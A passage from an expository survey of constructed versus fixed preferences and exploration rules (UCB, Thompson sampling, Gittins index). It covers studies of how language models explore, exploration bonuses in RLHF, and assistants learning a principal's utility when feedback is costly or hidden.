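A third test is whether different ways of asking about an option give the same answer. If a person has a fixed value for each of two gambles, she should put the higher price on the one she would choose. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which people quite often chose the gamble they had valued less. The way an option is described can also change people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, even if the two figures imply the same chances.

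Such disagreements show that at least one method fails to measure a fixed preference, but someone who believes preferences are discovered can still call them errors. Agreement is also weak evidence of a fixed preference if the same person gives both answers, since she may remember the first and match it. Agreement would be stronger evidence if people who met the options in different orders, with different anchors, reached the same ranking after trying everything.

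Stable choices are consistent with both views. Someone who buys bread every day may prefer it, or she may have stopped experimenting too soon. But she may also have had no preference at first, happened to pick bread, and kept buying it. Ariely and colleagues think people often treat an early, partly arbitrary decision as a precedent for later ones.

Sensible reactions to prices don't settle whether people have fixed preferences either. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that even shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford will, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. If a shopper divides \$12 at random between apples and bread, she buys six apples on average when they cost a dollar each and three when they cost two. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) proves a related result for consumers who can process only limited information. Their average purchases still obey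 a standard law of demand when an arbitrary function replaces their preferences.

### When experience changes the preference

Tastes can also be real at any given moment and still change because of what a person does. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod, in *Coping with Complexity* (1984), modelled a decision-maker whose utility function changes in response to surprise. She acts on an incomplete picture of the world, and if things turn out better than she expected, she comes to value what she was doing more. Cohen and Axelrod showed that this can lead to better results than keeping her utility fixed, because the change in her values can make up for something missing from her picture.

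For example, a cook who thinks cleaning matters only for appearances may be surprised by how well the week goes after she scrubs the kitchen. If she comes to like cleanliness for its own sake, she will keep scrubbing and less food will spoil, even if she never learns that dirt was causing the spoilage. In Cyert and DeGroot's model, she would respond to the same surprise only by revising her estimate of a fixed taste.

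Choosing something can also change how much people value it. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often rate an option higher after choosing it and lower after rejecting it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Most people have weak or uncertain preferences about foods they have never eaten. If each refusal made the diner think a little less of celeriac, she would grow more pessimistic without any new evidence about its taste. This would add to the hot stove effect.

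The proof that information never has negative value also assumed that a trial changes only what the learner knows. Suppose that tasting celeriac halved the diner's later enjoyment of carrots, from 5 to 2.5. She would still have a 30 per cent chance of finding a vegetable worth 10, but otherwise her best dinner would be carrots at 2.5. Her later dinners would average 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 4.75, less than the 5 she gets now.

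### Experiences nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this kind of calculation fails for some decisions. Her main example is having a first child. A person can't know what this will be like for her until she has done it, so she can't assign it a value beforehand. It may also change what she cares about most, so even with an accurate forecast she would not know whether to follow her present preferences or her later ones.

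The diner can plan around celeriac because she has eaten other vegetables and can list its possible values, with a probability for each. Paul denies that prospective parents can make such a list from their own experience. They could use other parents' reports as a prior, but Paul objects that these don't reveal what parenthood would be like for a particular person, and that someone who relied on them alone would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life.

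More information would not solve the second problem. Suppose a woman would prefer being childless if she remained childless, and being a parent if she had a child. Whichever she chose, she would later think she had chosen well. We can't use regret to decide between the two lives, because measuring regret requires a single utility function and here there are two. Comparing how satisfied she would be in each life would require a common scale for both sets of preferences. In the vegetable example, carrots and an empty plate fixed the scale, but that works only if her feelings about both stay the same.

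Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to find out what the new life and its preferences would be like. Discovery is then valuable in itself, whereas in Delaney and colleagues' theory it is valuable only because it improves later choices.

### If tastes drift, or were never there

Slow drift leaves most of the theory intact but makes information less valuable, because it goes out of date. Suppose that before each round there is a probability $s$ that the shopper's taste for the unfamiliar fruit is drawn afresh from her original prior. She should now try the fruit only if

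$$\delta(1-s) > 0.85 .$$

The chance of a change in taste has the same effect on her decision as extra impatience. If $s$ is 5 per cent, the discount factor she needs for a trial to be worthwhile rises from 0.85 to about 0.89. If $s$ is above 15 per cent, a trial isn't worthwhile however patient she is. But a shopper who is patient enough to try the fruit once will eventually retry it even if she disliked it. If $s$ is 5 per cent, the probability that she would like it rises from zero just after a bad trial to about 13 per cent twenty rounds later.

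Much more fails if no utility function lies behind her choices. An estimate can be too low only if there is a true value. Without one, regret, calibration and the value of information have no clear meaning, and neither does the claim that she is missing a food she would prefer. Her experiences could still be pleasant or unpleasant, and she could still learn to predict which ones will be pleasant. Even that may be harder than it seems, because *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, questions whether people can always tell if a familiar experience is pleasant.

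Some decisions about other people's welfare can be made without settling whether people have fixed preferences. *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis* (Sugden, 2005) proposes a way to value public projects that does not require people to have coherent preferences. The analyst imagines a market for the project's benefits. If people's valuations depend on the imagined method of payment, the analyst uses the method closest to a real market. This gives a government a consistent procedure, though it can't show that people would be better off with the result.

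### Preferences as a target for AI

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences also need to know whether those preferences are worth satisfying. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences should not be the ultimate target. They point out that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or honesty, which a record of choices leaves out. If one diner eats celeriac for its flavour and another for her health, an assistant that has only a record of their orders can't tell what to offer each of them when the celeriac runs out.

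A utility function also ranks every pair of options, which people may be unable to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher income abroad, would decide the matter, but here it might not.

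Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant can handle one kind of preference change by aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed. Their example is Chan and colleagues' work on people who are still learning their own tastes. This approach doesn't help when values change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to an oppressive environment, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

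Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that society agree on standards for a good assistant, and that developers train general-purpose AI systems to meet them. Such an assistant would remain unsure about a person's values, help her think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and let her values change without manipulating her. It would still have to learn each user's preferences. They also consider a learned utility function reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, so their argument largely doesn't affect the vegetable problem. It applies more strongly to an assistant that advises someone for years, but the proposed standards raise a similar difficulty there, because someone must decide which changes in a person's values are acceptable.

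*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that widely accepted rules for rational preferences are easy to find, and that developers should build them into a system before deployment so that it does not simply copy people's mistakes. This conflicts with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that a rational person need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Broad agreement on some rules, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, would still leave open whether everyone must be able to rank democracy against material security.

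*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism, arguing that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging even when developers try to represent varied values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer models of value that include norms and social roles. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what a coherent system would look like without explaining how to train one.

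Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as something that changes during the interaction, with separate layers for immediate wants, goals, identity and values. They would have an AI system improve a person's well-being within limits on how far it may change her. One limit is that she should endorse what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with. A system could meet that condition by changing what she endorses, so they also call for limits on manipulation. But they want the system to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which it can't observe and has to estimate. So even in a theory built on constructed preferences, the system has something to discover about the person.

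*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) recommends that AI systems learn what people reject instead of what they prefer, arguing that prohibitions are finite and learning them can converge. This is more promising for harmful conduct than for matters of taste. A diner who has never eaten celeriac may reject it every time because she wrongly expects to dislike it, and a system that learned from her rejections would converge on the same error.

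## Rules that make a learner explore, and what they cost

A diner who wrongly expects to dislike celeriac will keep refusing it if she always goes by her current estimates. To correct such an error, a learner needs a rule that sometimes picks an option other than the one that looks best. Bandit theorists have several such rules. Most don't depend on how patient the learner is, and all assume that she can recover from a bad trial.

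### Optimism, random draws and schedules

The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest total. Options with few trials get a larger bonus. In UCB1, a version for payoffs between 0 and 1 that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, the learner tries every option once and from then on picks the option with the largest

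$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average payoff she has seen from option $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times she has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far.

This bonus counters the hot stove effect by overrating options the learner has rarely tried. Foster and Rakhlin's greedy learner gave up on the better of two options after a single bad trial. Under UCB1, after three rounds of the first option, which always pays 1/2, and one of the second, which paid nothing, the first scores 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46 and the second scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67. The learner therefore tries the second option again in the fifth round. If the result is bad again, the learner will wait longer before the next attempt, but will always return eventually, because $\ln t$ keeps growing while the option goes untried and its $N_a$ stays fixed.

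William Thompson proposed *Thompson sampling* in 1933. In each round the learner draws one set of utility parameters at random from her current probability distribution, picks the option that would be best if those parameters were true, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The shopkeeper who tried selling soap at 10 saw three customers walk out and was left with a 2.3 per cent probability that 10 was the better price. With Thompson sampling she would charge 10 to about one customer in 44. If 10 really is better, those occasional sales will raise the probability and she will charge it more often. The method can't help a learner whose prior gives an option no chance of being the best.

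A simpler method is the *ε-greedy* rule, in which the learner picks an option at random in a fraction ε of rounds and is greedy in the rest. With two options and ε at 10 per cent, she tries an option she has wrongly rejected every 20 rounds on average. But she continues the random trials even after she has learned everything. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, she loses 12.5 units of utility per thousand rounds this way, compared with 250 for a greedy learner stuck on the worse option.

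She can reduce this loss by exploring less often over time, as long as she doesn't cut back too quickly. If she picks at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, she can expect about 7 random rounds in the first thousand and 14 in the first million, and the expected number grows without limit. With probability $1/t^2$, she can expect fewer than two in her whole life.

Slower learning can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. *Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of how organisations search, combines nearly greedy choices with slow learning, in which the learner moves her estimate only part of the way towards each new result. Suppose she values an option at 0.6 and the alternative at 0.5, and the first payoff is 0. If she moves a tenth of the way towards it, her estimate falls to 0.54, which is still above 0.5, so she tries the option again. In the simulations, slow learning worked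 better than explicit exploration when payoffs were noisy. When a single trial reveals an option's value, as with the shopper's fruit, slow learning has no advantage and the learner needs to explore deliberately.

### The least regret a learner can expect

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how well any such rule can do. It applies to rules that work reasonably well on every problem, in the sense that their regret always grows more slowly than any power of $T$. For these rules,

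$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\mu_a<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_a}{\mathrm{KL}(P_a,P^*)}.$$

Here $P_a$ is the payoff distribution of option $a$ and $P^*$ is that of the best option. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how quickly a learner who sees payoffs from $P_a$ could tell that they don't come from $P^*$. If one option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.0204. In the long run the learner must try the worse option about $49\ln T$ times, which gives a regret of about $4.9\ln T$.

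UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep regret over $T$ rounds to a multiple of $\ln T$. Since $\ln T$ has no upper limit, a learner who follows either rule never stops exploring when payoffs are noisy. Continuing to explore is worthwhile over an endless future in which every round counts equally, but it may not be for a learner who discounts future payoffs.

### The Gittins index and the impatient shopper

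John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the best policy for a learner who discounts future rewards is simple, provided that the options are unrelated, are always available and don't change while she isn't using them. She gives each option a number, now called the *Gittins index*, and picks the option with the highest. An option's index is the value of a safe option that would leave her indifferent between taking the safe option for ever and trying the uncertain one with the right to switch to the safe one at any time.

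The shopper's fruit is worth 80 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise, and one trial reveals which. If the safe option is worth $z$, she is indifferent when

$$\frac{z}{1-\delta} = 48 + \frac{\delta\,(0.2\times 80 + 0.8\,z)}{1-\delta},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
z = \frac{48-32\delta}{1-0.8\delta}.$$

The index is 62.2 at a discount factor of 0.8, 65 at 0.85 and 68.6 at 0.9. Bread is worth 65, so she tries the fruit only if her discount factor is above 0.85, which matches the earlier trial condition. For someone who cares only about tonight, the index is 48, the fruit's mean, and it rises towards 80 as the discount factor approaches 1.

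Now suppose that the shop always stocks ten unrelated fruits of this kind. The table compares the expected discounted value of three ways of shopping. The last column is for a shopper who tries all ten fruits in the first ten rounds and then sticks to the best food she has found.

| Discount factor | Index of an untried fruit | Bread for ever | Gittins index | All ten fruits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
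| 0.8 | 62.2 | 325 | 325 | 256 |
| 0.9 | 68.6 | 650 | 684 | 586 |
| 0.99 | 78.5 | 6,500 | 7,715 | 7,548 |

The shopper with a discount factor of 0.8 loses about a fifth of her lifetime utility if she starts by trying every option once, as UCB1 does. From the eleventh round she will average 78.4 a round instead of 65, but those rounds carry only 11 per cent of the total weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, some exploration is worthwhile. The Gittins shopper tries fruits one at a time and stops at the first one worth 80, because the index of each untried fruit is only 68.6.

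Thompson sampling is less wasteful, but it also takes no account of the shopper's patience. With a single fruit on sale, she draws the value 80 in a fifth of rounds, so she tries the fruit after a few rounds on average. At a discount factor of 0.8 this gives her 322, compared with 325 for never trying it. At 0.9 it gives her 657, compared with 660 for trying it at once. An assistant that explores on someone's behalf therefore needs to know how patient that person is, but the usual forms of UCB and Thompson sampling have no parameter for this.

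A shopper who follows the Gittins index at 0.8 never tries any of the ten fruits, although there is an 89 per cent chance that she would love at least one of them.

### When a greedy learner locks in

Some learners need no exploration rule. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when greedy choice succeeds and when it fails. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which gives every option a value, and one of them is true. In each round it finds the hypothesis that best fits the payoffs so far and picks the best option under that hypothesis.

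Whether this works depends on whether the list contains a *decoy*, a false set of values that makes an inferior option look best but is right about that option's value. If the fruit is worth 80, then "bread 65, fruit 40" is a decoy. A shopper who believes it eats bread, gets the 65 she expected and never sees evidence against it. If she had known from the start that the fruit was worth either 70 or 80, there would be no decoy, because bread at 65 wouldn't be the best food in either case. There would also be no decoy if she knew that carrots and celeriac were worth 12 together, because once she learned that carrots are worth 5, she could then work out that celeriac is worth 7.

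Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, regret grows only logarithmically, whatever data the learner starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one noisy sample of each option, it has some chance of picking the inferior option in every later round. This happens if the first samples of the other options happen to match the decoy's predictions and the inferior option's average payoff then stays close to its true mean forever. The probability of this may be very small, but regret then grows in proportion to time, so this case eventually dominates the expected regret.

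When there is no decoy, greedy choice succeeds, but so does any learner that avoids options offering neither a possible gain nor new information. In several standard families of problems, such as those where payoffs depend linearly on an option's features, greedy choice fails in almost every instance. It does better when circumstances vary enough from round to round, because different options then look best at different times and the learner samples them without deliberately exploring.

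Whether a greedy learner gets stuck also depends on how it handles uncertainty. Harrison and colleagues' greedy seller could get stuck at an uninformative price because she averaged over two possible demand curves. A seller who instead charged the best price for whichever curve fitted better would find out which was true, because the two curves differ at each curve's best price.

Even so, there are practical reasons to be greedy. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration on a website with many users burdens the present user for the benefit of later ones, and that a platform can't force people to try new products. The first reason is weaker when the same person bears the burden of a trial and benefits from what it reveals.

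### Whether language models explore enough

Developers increasingly let language models choose actions by reading a record of past choices and payoffs and writing the next choice. This setup does not require the model to explore, so researchers compare models with UCB and Thompson sampling. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes these two methods as natural upper-bound references because both have theoretical guarantees.

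In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 presses on a set of ten buttons with unknown average payoffs. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. The models did almost all of this exploring in the first ten presses. When they had to answer without first reasoning in writing, they tried only a quarter of the buttons.

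The models struggled partly because they did not act on what they had worked out. When the researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to calculate UCB scores and follow them, it identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written reasoning. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

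When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB, so it could use information it would not have gathered itself. They also trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on such problems, and adding a bonus of 1 each time it pressed an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

Larger models can also commit to one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model passed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. In many of the 30 runs, the model settled on one helper, often the worse one, within a few rounds and used it for nearly all of the 50 questions. UCB chose the better helper more often but kept using the other.

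That pattern does less harm than it appears to over so short a run. A model that picks a helper at random and never changes loses 2.5 correct answers out of 50 on average, and so does one that divides the questions equally. Even after each helper has answered 25 questions, the gap between their observed success rates has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the true gap of 0.1. The habit would lose many more correct answers over thousands of questions, when a learner that explored for longer could have identified the better helper.

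In larger tasks, Choi and colleagues found that asking models to balance exploration and exploitation often gave worse results than choosing helpers at random. They had more success when a separate program made the choice, using a version of UCB called LinUCB. It describes each option by a list of features $x$ and picks the option with the highest

$$\hat\theta^{\top}x + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x},$$

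where $\hat\theta$ holds the estimated value of each feature, $A$ records the features of past choices and $\alpha$ sets the amount of exploration. The bonus shrinks for options that resemble ones the learner has already tried. This would suit a diner whose taste for celeriac is related to her taste for celery.

A model also starts with expectations from its training text. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had three models choose among options with different kinds of names. In one task the options were fields to farm, and the payoffs had no noise, so planting each field once would have shown which was best. The researchers scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best field, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B both scored 0.15, the same as UCB1, while OLMo 3.1 scored 0.47. When the best field was named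 "Arid Desert" and the worst "Productive Grassland", Gemini still scored 0.15, but Qwen rose to 0.28 and OLMo to 0.97.

OLMo behaved like the students in the bean game who were wrongly told to avoid good beans. The names acted as a prior, and the model seldom chose the field that would have corrected that prior. Misleading names also raised Gemini's regret from 0.15 to 0.56 when it recommended clothes. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all the payoffs were negative, even though subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change the best choice.

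More capable models seem to explore more. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in text-based environments without giving them a task and counted how many of the important places, objects and states they found. GPT-4.1 found 49.3 per cent on average and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent. Exploring first raised GPT-4.1's success rate on later tasks by 2.0 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.6. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) compared people and AI agents learning unfamiliar games, and the best human player still reached a higher top score than any agent tested. *Learn2Play Bench* attributes this to people trying more varied strategies, while agents more often repeated what had already worked.

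### Answers that nobody rates

Missing feedback also affects how language models learn what people want. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of the language model's answers, train the language model towards answers with a higher estimated reward, and repeat. They normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

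where $r$ is the reward, playing the part of the principal's utility. They also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model gives each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$.

People can rate only the answers that the model writes. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts. If people rate 1,000 pairs of answers, they have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. If they don't see it, the reward model has to estimate its value from its resemblance to other answers, and if the estimate is low, training makes the answer even rarer. Yet a perfectly trained model would give this answer 69 per cent of the time if its true reward were 1 higher than that of every other answer and $\beta$ were 0.1.

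The obvious remedy is an exploratory bonus like UCB's. A language model has far too many possible answers to count the trials of each, so several research groups have built optimism into the fitting of the reward model. Among the reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, they prefer one under which the best possible model would score highly. (When developers can't collect new comparisons, they often do the opposite and mark down uncertain answers.)

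*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that the basic form of this bonus has no effect under the usual penalty. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward raises the bonus but changes no comparison between answers, so training produces the same language model as it would without the bonus. Under some other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the starting model already gives often. Earlier methods did explore in practice, but only because their developers had approximated the formula.

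Their replacement directly rewards moving away from common answers. In its simplest form it adds

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y)\big],$$

so that the model $\pi$ scores better if it gives less probability to what the starting model usually writes. The researchers apply it only to answers that lost their comparison, to avoid pushing down good ones.

### Which answers to compare

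A bonus is not enough if the comparisons don't test the answers it favours. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An existing method called VPO draws both answers in each comparison from the current model. If the good answer is missing from the first pair, optimism itself causes a lock-in. The most optimistic reward function that fits the data puts one of the poor answers at the top of the scale and the good one at the bottom. The model then almost stops giving the good answer, so people are left comparing the two poor ones. With a probability of at least 0.16, the model stays at least 0.5 short of the best achievable score until about round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale. When $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is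 about 11,000 rounds.

Other methods compare each new answer with one from the fixed reference policy. This fails when the reference policy is poor. Suppose the policy nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and two new answers are worth 10 and 8. The first beats the reference answer 99.995 per cent of the time and the second 99.97 per cent, so thousands of comparisons would barely separate them. If people compared the two new answers directly, the better one would win 88 per cent of the time.

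Li and Yan turn this into a lower bound. If the reference policy gives each of the two good answers with probability $1/\kappa$, then with probability at least 1/64 the model falls at least 0.01 short in every round from the second up to the smaller of $\kappa$ and $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$. Both bounds are small, so the result proves that a long failure is possible but not that it is common.

In each round of their own method, a person compares an answer from the current model with one from the previous model, so the point of comparison moves as the model improves. The bonus measures how much an answer might improve on the current model. They prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, and only polynomially with the number of answers and the reward scale. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.02, the exponent is 0.505, so regret grows at close to the square root of $T$.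 The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed set of answers, and they ran no experiments.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar design that developers can use on real language models. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, gives a bonus for the predicted chance of beating a comparison model, rather than for predicted reward. It trains in stages, and the model from each stage becomes the comparison model for the next. The number of comparisons it needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward is proportional to $R^7/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ is the reward range. Earlier guarantees grew exponentially with $R$. Ignoring constants, though, $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ passes 21, so the improvement matters most where one answer is overwhelmingly better than another.

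### What the bonuses gain in practice

The measured gains are mostly small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO's answers beat the starting model's 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for ordinary training without a bonus and 73.0 per cent for XPO, an earlier method with a bonus. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO scored 40.1, ordinary training 36.1 and XPO 38.2. In a separate test of the choice of comparison partner, a model given three rounds of ordinary training won 91.2 per cent of the time if both answers compared in training came from the current model, and 89.4 per cent if one came from the starting model.

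Li, Oh and Li found similar differences in general conversation. With a Llama 3 model, their bonuses raised the win rate from 73.1 per cent to between 74.3 and 75.0. The gain was larger on mathematics problems chosen because the starting model rarely solved them. A Qwen model trained on 12,000 of these without a bonus found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 56.9 per cent of test problems, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 61.9 to 62.8 per cent when trained with one. This fits the theory, since exploration should help most where good answers are rare. In both groups' conversation tests, another model stood in for the human raters during training, so the results show how well the methods learn that model's preferences.

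A learner may also explore enough without a bonus if developers collect enough comparisons at a time. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied the plain method, in which both answers come from the current model. They prove that if each batch is large enough, every update makes the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The total number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while a learner that sees only the starting model's answers needs a number that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

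This is compatible with the failures Li and Yan describe, where people judge one pair per round. A large batch is likely to include some unusual answers by chance, which people can then rate. But the batch size Kim and colleagues require depends on how well the starting model covers the answers the ideal model would give. If the best answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a batch must contain thousands of comparisons before anyone is likely to see it.

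## Learning someone else's utility when feedback is missing or costly

Someone who eats a disappointing fruit stops overrating it. An assistant that buys the fruit for her learns only what she reports or shows, so if she gives no sign of disappointment, it may keep buying the fruit for years. Its underestimates persist, as before, because it avoids the options it underrates, but now its overestimates can persist too, because it doesn't receive the payoff when it acts on them.

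Suppose an assistant can carry out a plan that is worth 90 to the principal with probability 0.7 and 50 otherwise, or take a safe option worth 65. The plan is worth 78 on average, so without feedback the assistant carries it out in every round. If it first asks her what the plan is worth and she knows, it can use the plan when it is worth 90 and the safe option otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 65 = 82.5. Her answer raises the average by 4.5 per round, so if asking reduces the total by 10, it is worthwhile only if at least three rounds remain.

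A principal choosing for herself would not need such a question. She would carry out the plan once, with the same average of 78, see how it went, and average 82.5 from then on. The assistant learns nothing from the first round, so it keeps choosing the same plan. If a hundred principals have such assistants and the prior is calibrated, about thirty of them get 50 in every round when they could have had 65.

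When an option looks worse than the safe one, learning the principal's taste costs more if she doesn't yet know it herself. The unfamiliar fruit from the earlier example is worth 80 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise, and costs 17 to try. If the shopper knows whether she likes it, the assistant can skip the trial and ask her at a cost of 10, which the expected gain exceeds within four rounds. If she doesn't know, the assistant has to serve the fruit and then ask, because serving it alone would teach the assistant nothing. The combined cost is then 27, and the assistant needs ten later rounds to come out ahead.

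### When to pay for an answer

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study a bandit problem in which the learner sees a payoff only if it pays a fixed cost $c$. The payoff counts either way. Over $n$ rounds the learner's regret is

$$\text{Regret}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the payoff in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner pays to see it and 0 if not.

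This problem is harder than an ordinary bandit, with worst-case regret over $n$ rounds growing as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. A rough calculation explains the difference. A learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell apart two options whose average payoffs differ by $\Delta$. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse option adds only $\Delta$ to regret, so learning adds about $1/\Delta$ in total. If each observation adds $c$ instead, the total is about $c/\Delta^2$. Choosing the worse option in every round gives a regret of $n\Delta$. The worst gap is the one at which learning and not learning give the same regret, which is about $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit and $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$ when each observation adds $c$. Over a million rounds with $c = 1$, these are 1,000 and 10,000.

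The best policy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If the learner doesn't ask in this round, it will know nothing new in the next and have fewer rounds left to use an answer. It also shouldn't try an option that looks worse unless it means to ask about the result.

A learner can't use the exploration bonuses and random draws of the previous section to decide when to ask for feedback. Those rules pick the option that would be best under some plausible set of values, and under any such set, giving up reward to see an option's payoff is never better than taking the same payoff unseen. Krueger and colleagues add that a greedy learner, which estimates the value of one question at a time, stops asking too soon because a single answer seldom changes which option it would choose.

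In the example of the plan, suppose each of the principal's answers has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. If she says the plan is bad, the probability that it is good falls from 0.7 to about 0.37, and its expected value falls to 64.7, just below the safe option's 65. Asking once gains only 0.1 per round, so the assistant would need a hundred rounds to recover what it loses by asking. But it could ask again if she first says the plan is bad, and drop the plan only if she says so twice. Asking this way loses 13.8 on average and gains 2.2 per round, so it is worthwhile if at least seven rounds remain. With twenty rounds left, an assistant that considers only the next question would not ask, and would miss a net gain of about 30.

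Computing the best policy exactly takes too long. For options that either give a reward or don't, Krueger and colleagues estimate that it takes about $n^{2K}$ steps with $K$ options and $n$ rounds, or a trillion steps for two options and a thousand rounds. Their shortcut estimates how many questions it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best. The learner asks only if those questions would cost less than a set multiple of the regret expected from stopping now. In simulations this method never quite beat the alternatives, but it handled changes in the cost of a question better. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treat the choice as a planning problem in which the state includes the learner's own beliefs.

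### Payoffs that count but stay hidden

Often the learner can't simply buy an answer. A household robot may spill water while its owner is out. She would have objected if she had been there, and the spill is just as bad without her. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, built a model for such cases. An ordinary Markov decision process describes how each action brings a reward and changes the situation for the next action. Their version adds a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the learner sees the reward. At each step the learner sees either the true reward $r^E_t$ or a blank. The monitor can also have its own rewards $r^M_t$, such as the cost of interrupting the owner, and the learner should maximize

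$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\delta^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right],$$

including all the rewards it never sees. A blank therefore doesn't mean that nothing went wrong, and the robot gains nothing by avoiding its owner or breaking a sensor. (The owner in this model only reports or stays silent, whereas in the assistance games of the next section she also acts.)

Optimism can fail when a learner doesn't always see its rewards. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor where the learner starts at the left end, near a small coin, and a large coin lies at the far right. The learner sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a known penalty. An optimistic learner starts with a high estimate for every cell. If it could always see the rewards, it would try the small coin, lower its estimate and move on until it found the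 large one. But the penalty keeps it from ever pushing the button, so both coins keep the same high estimate and it always takes the nearer one. Thompson sampling has the same weakness, because pushing the button may not be the best action under any set of values the learner could draw.

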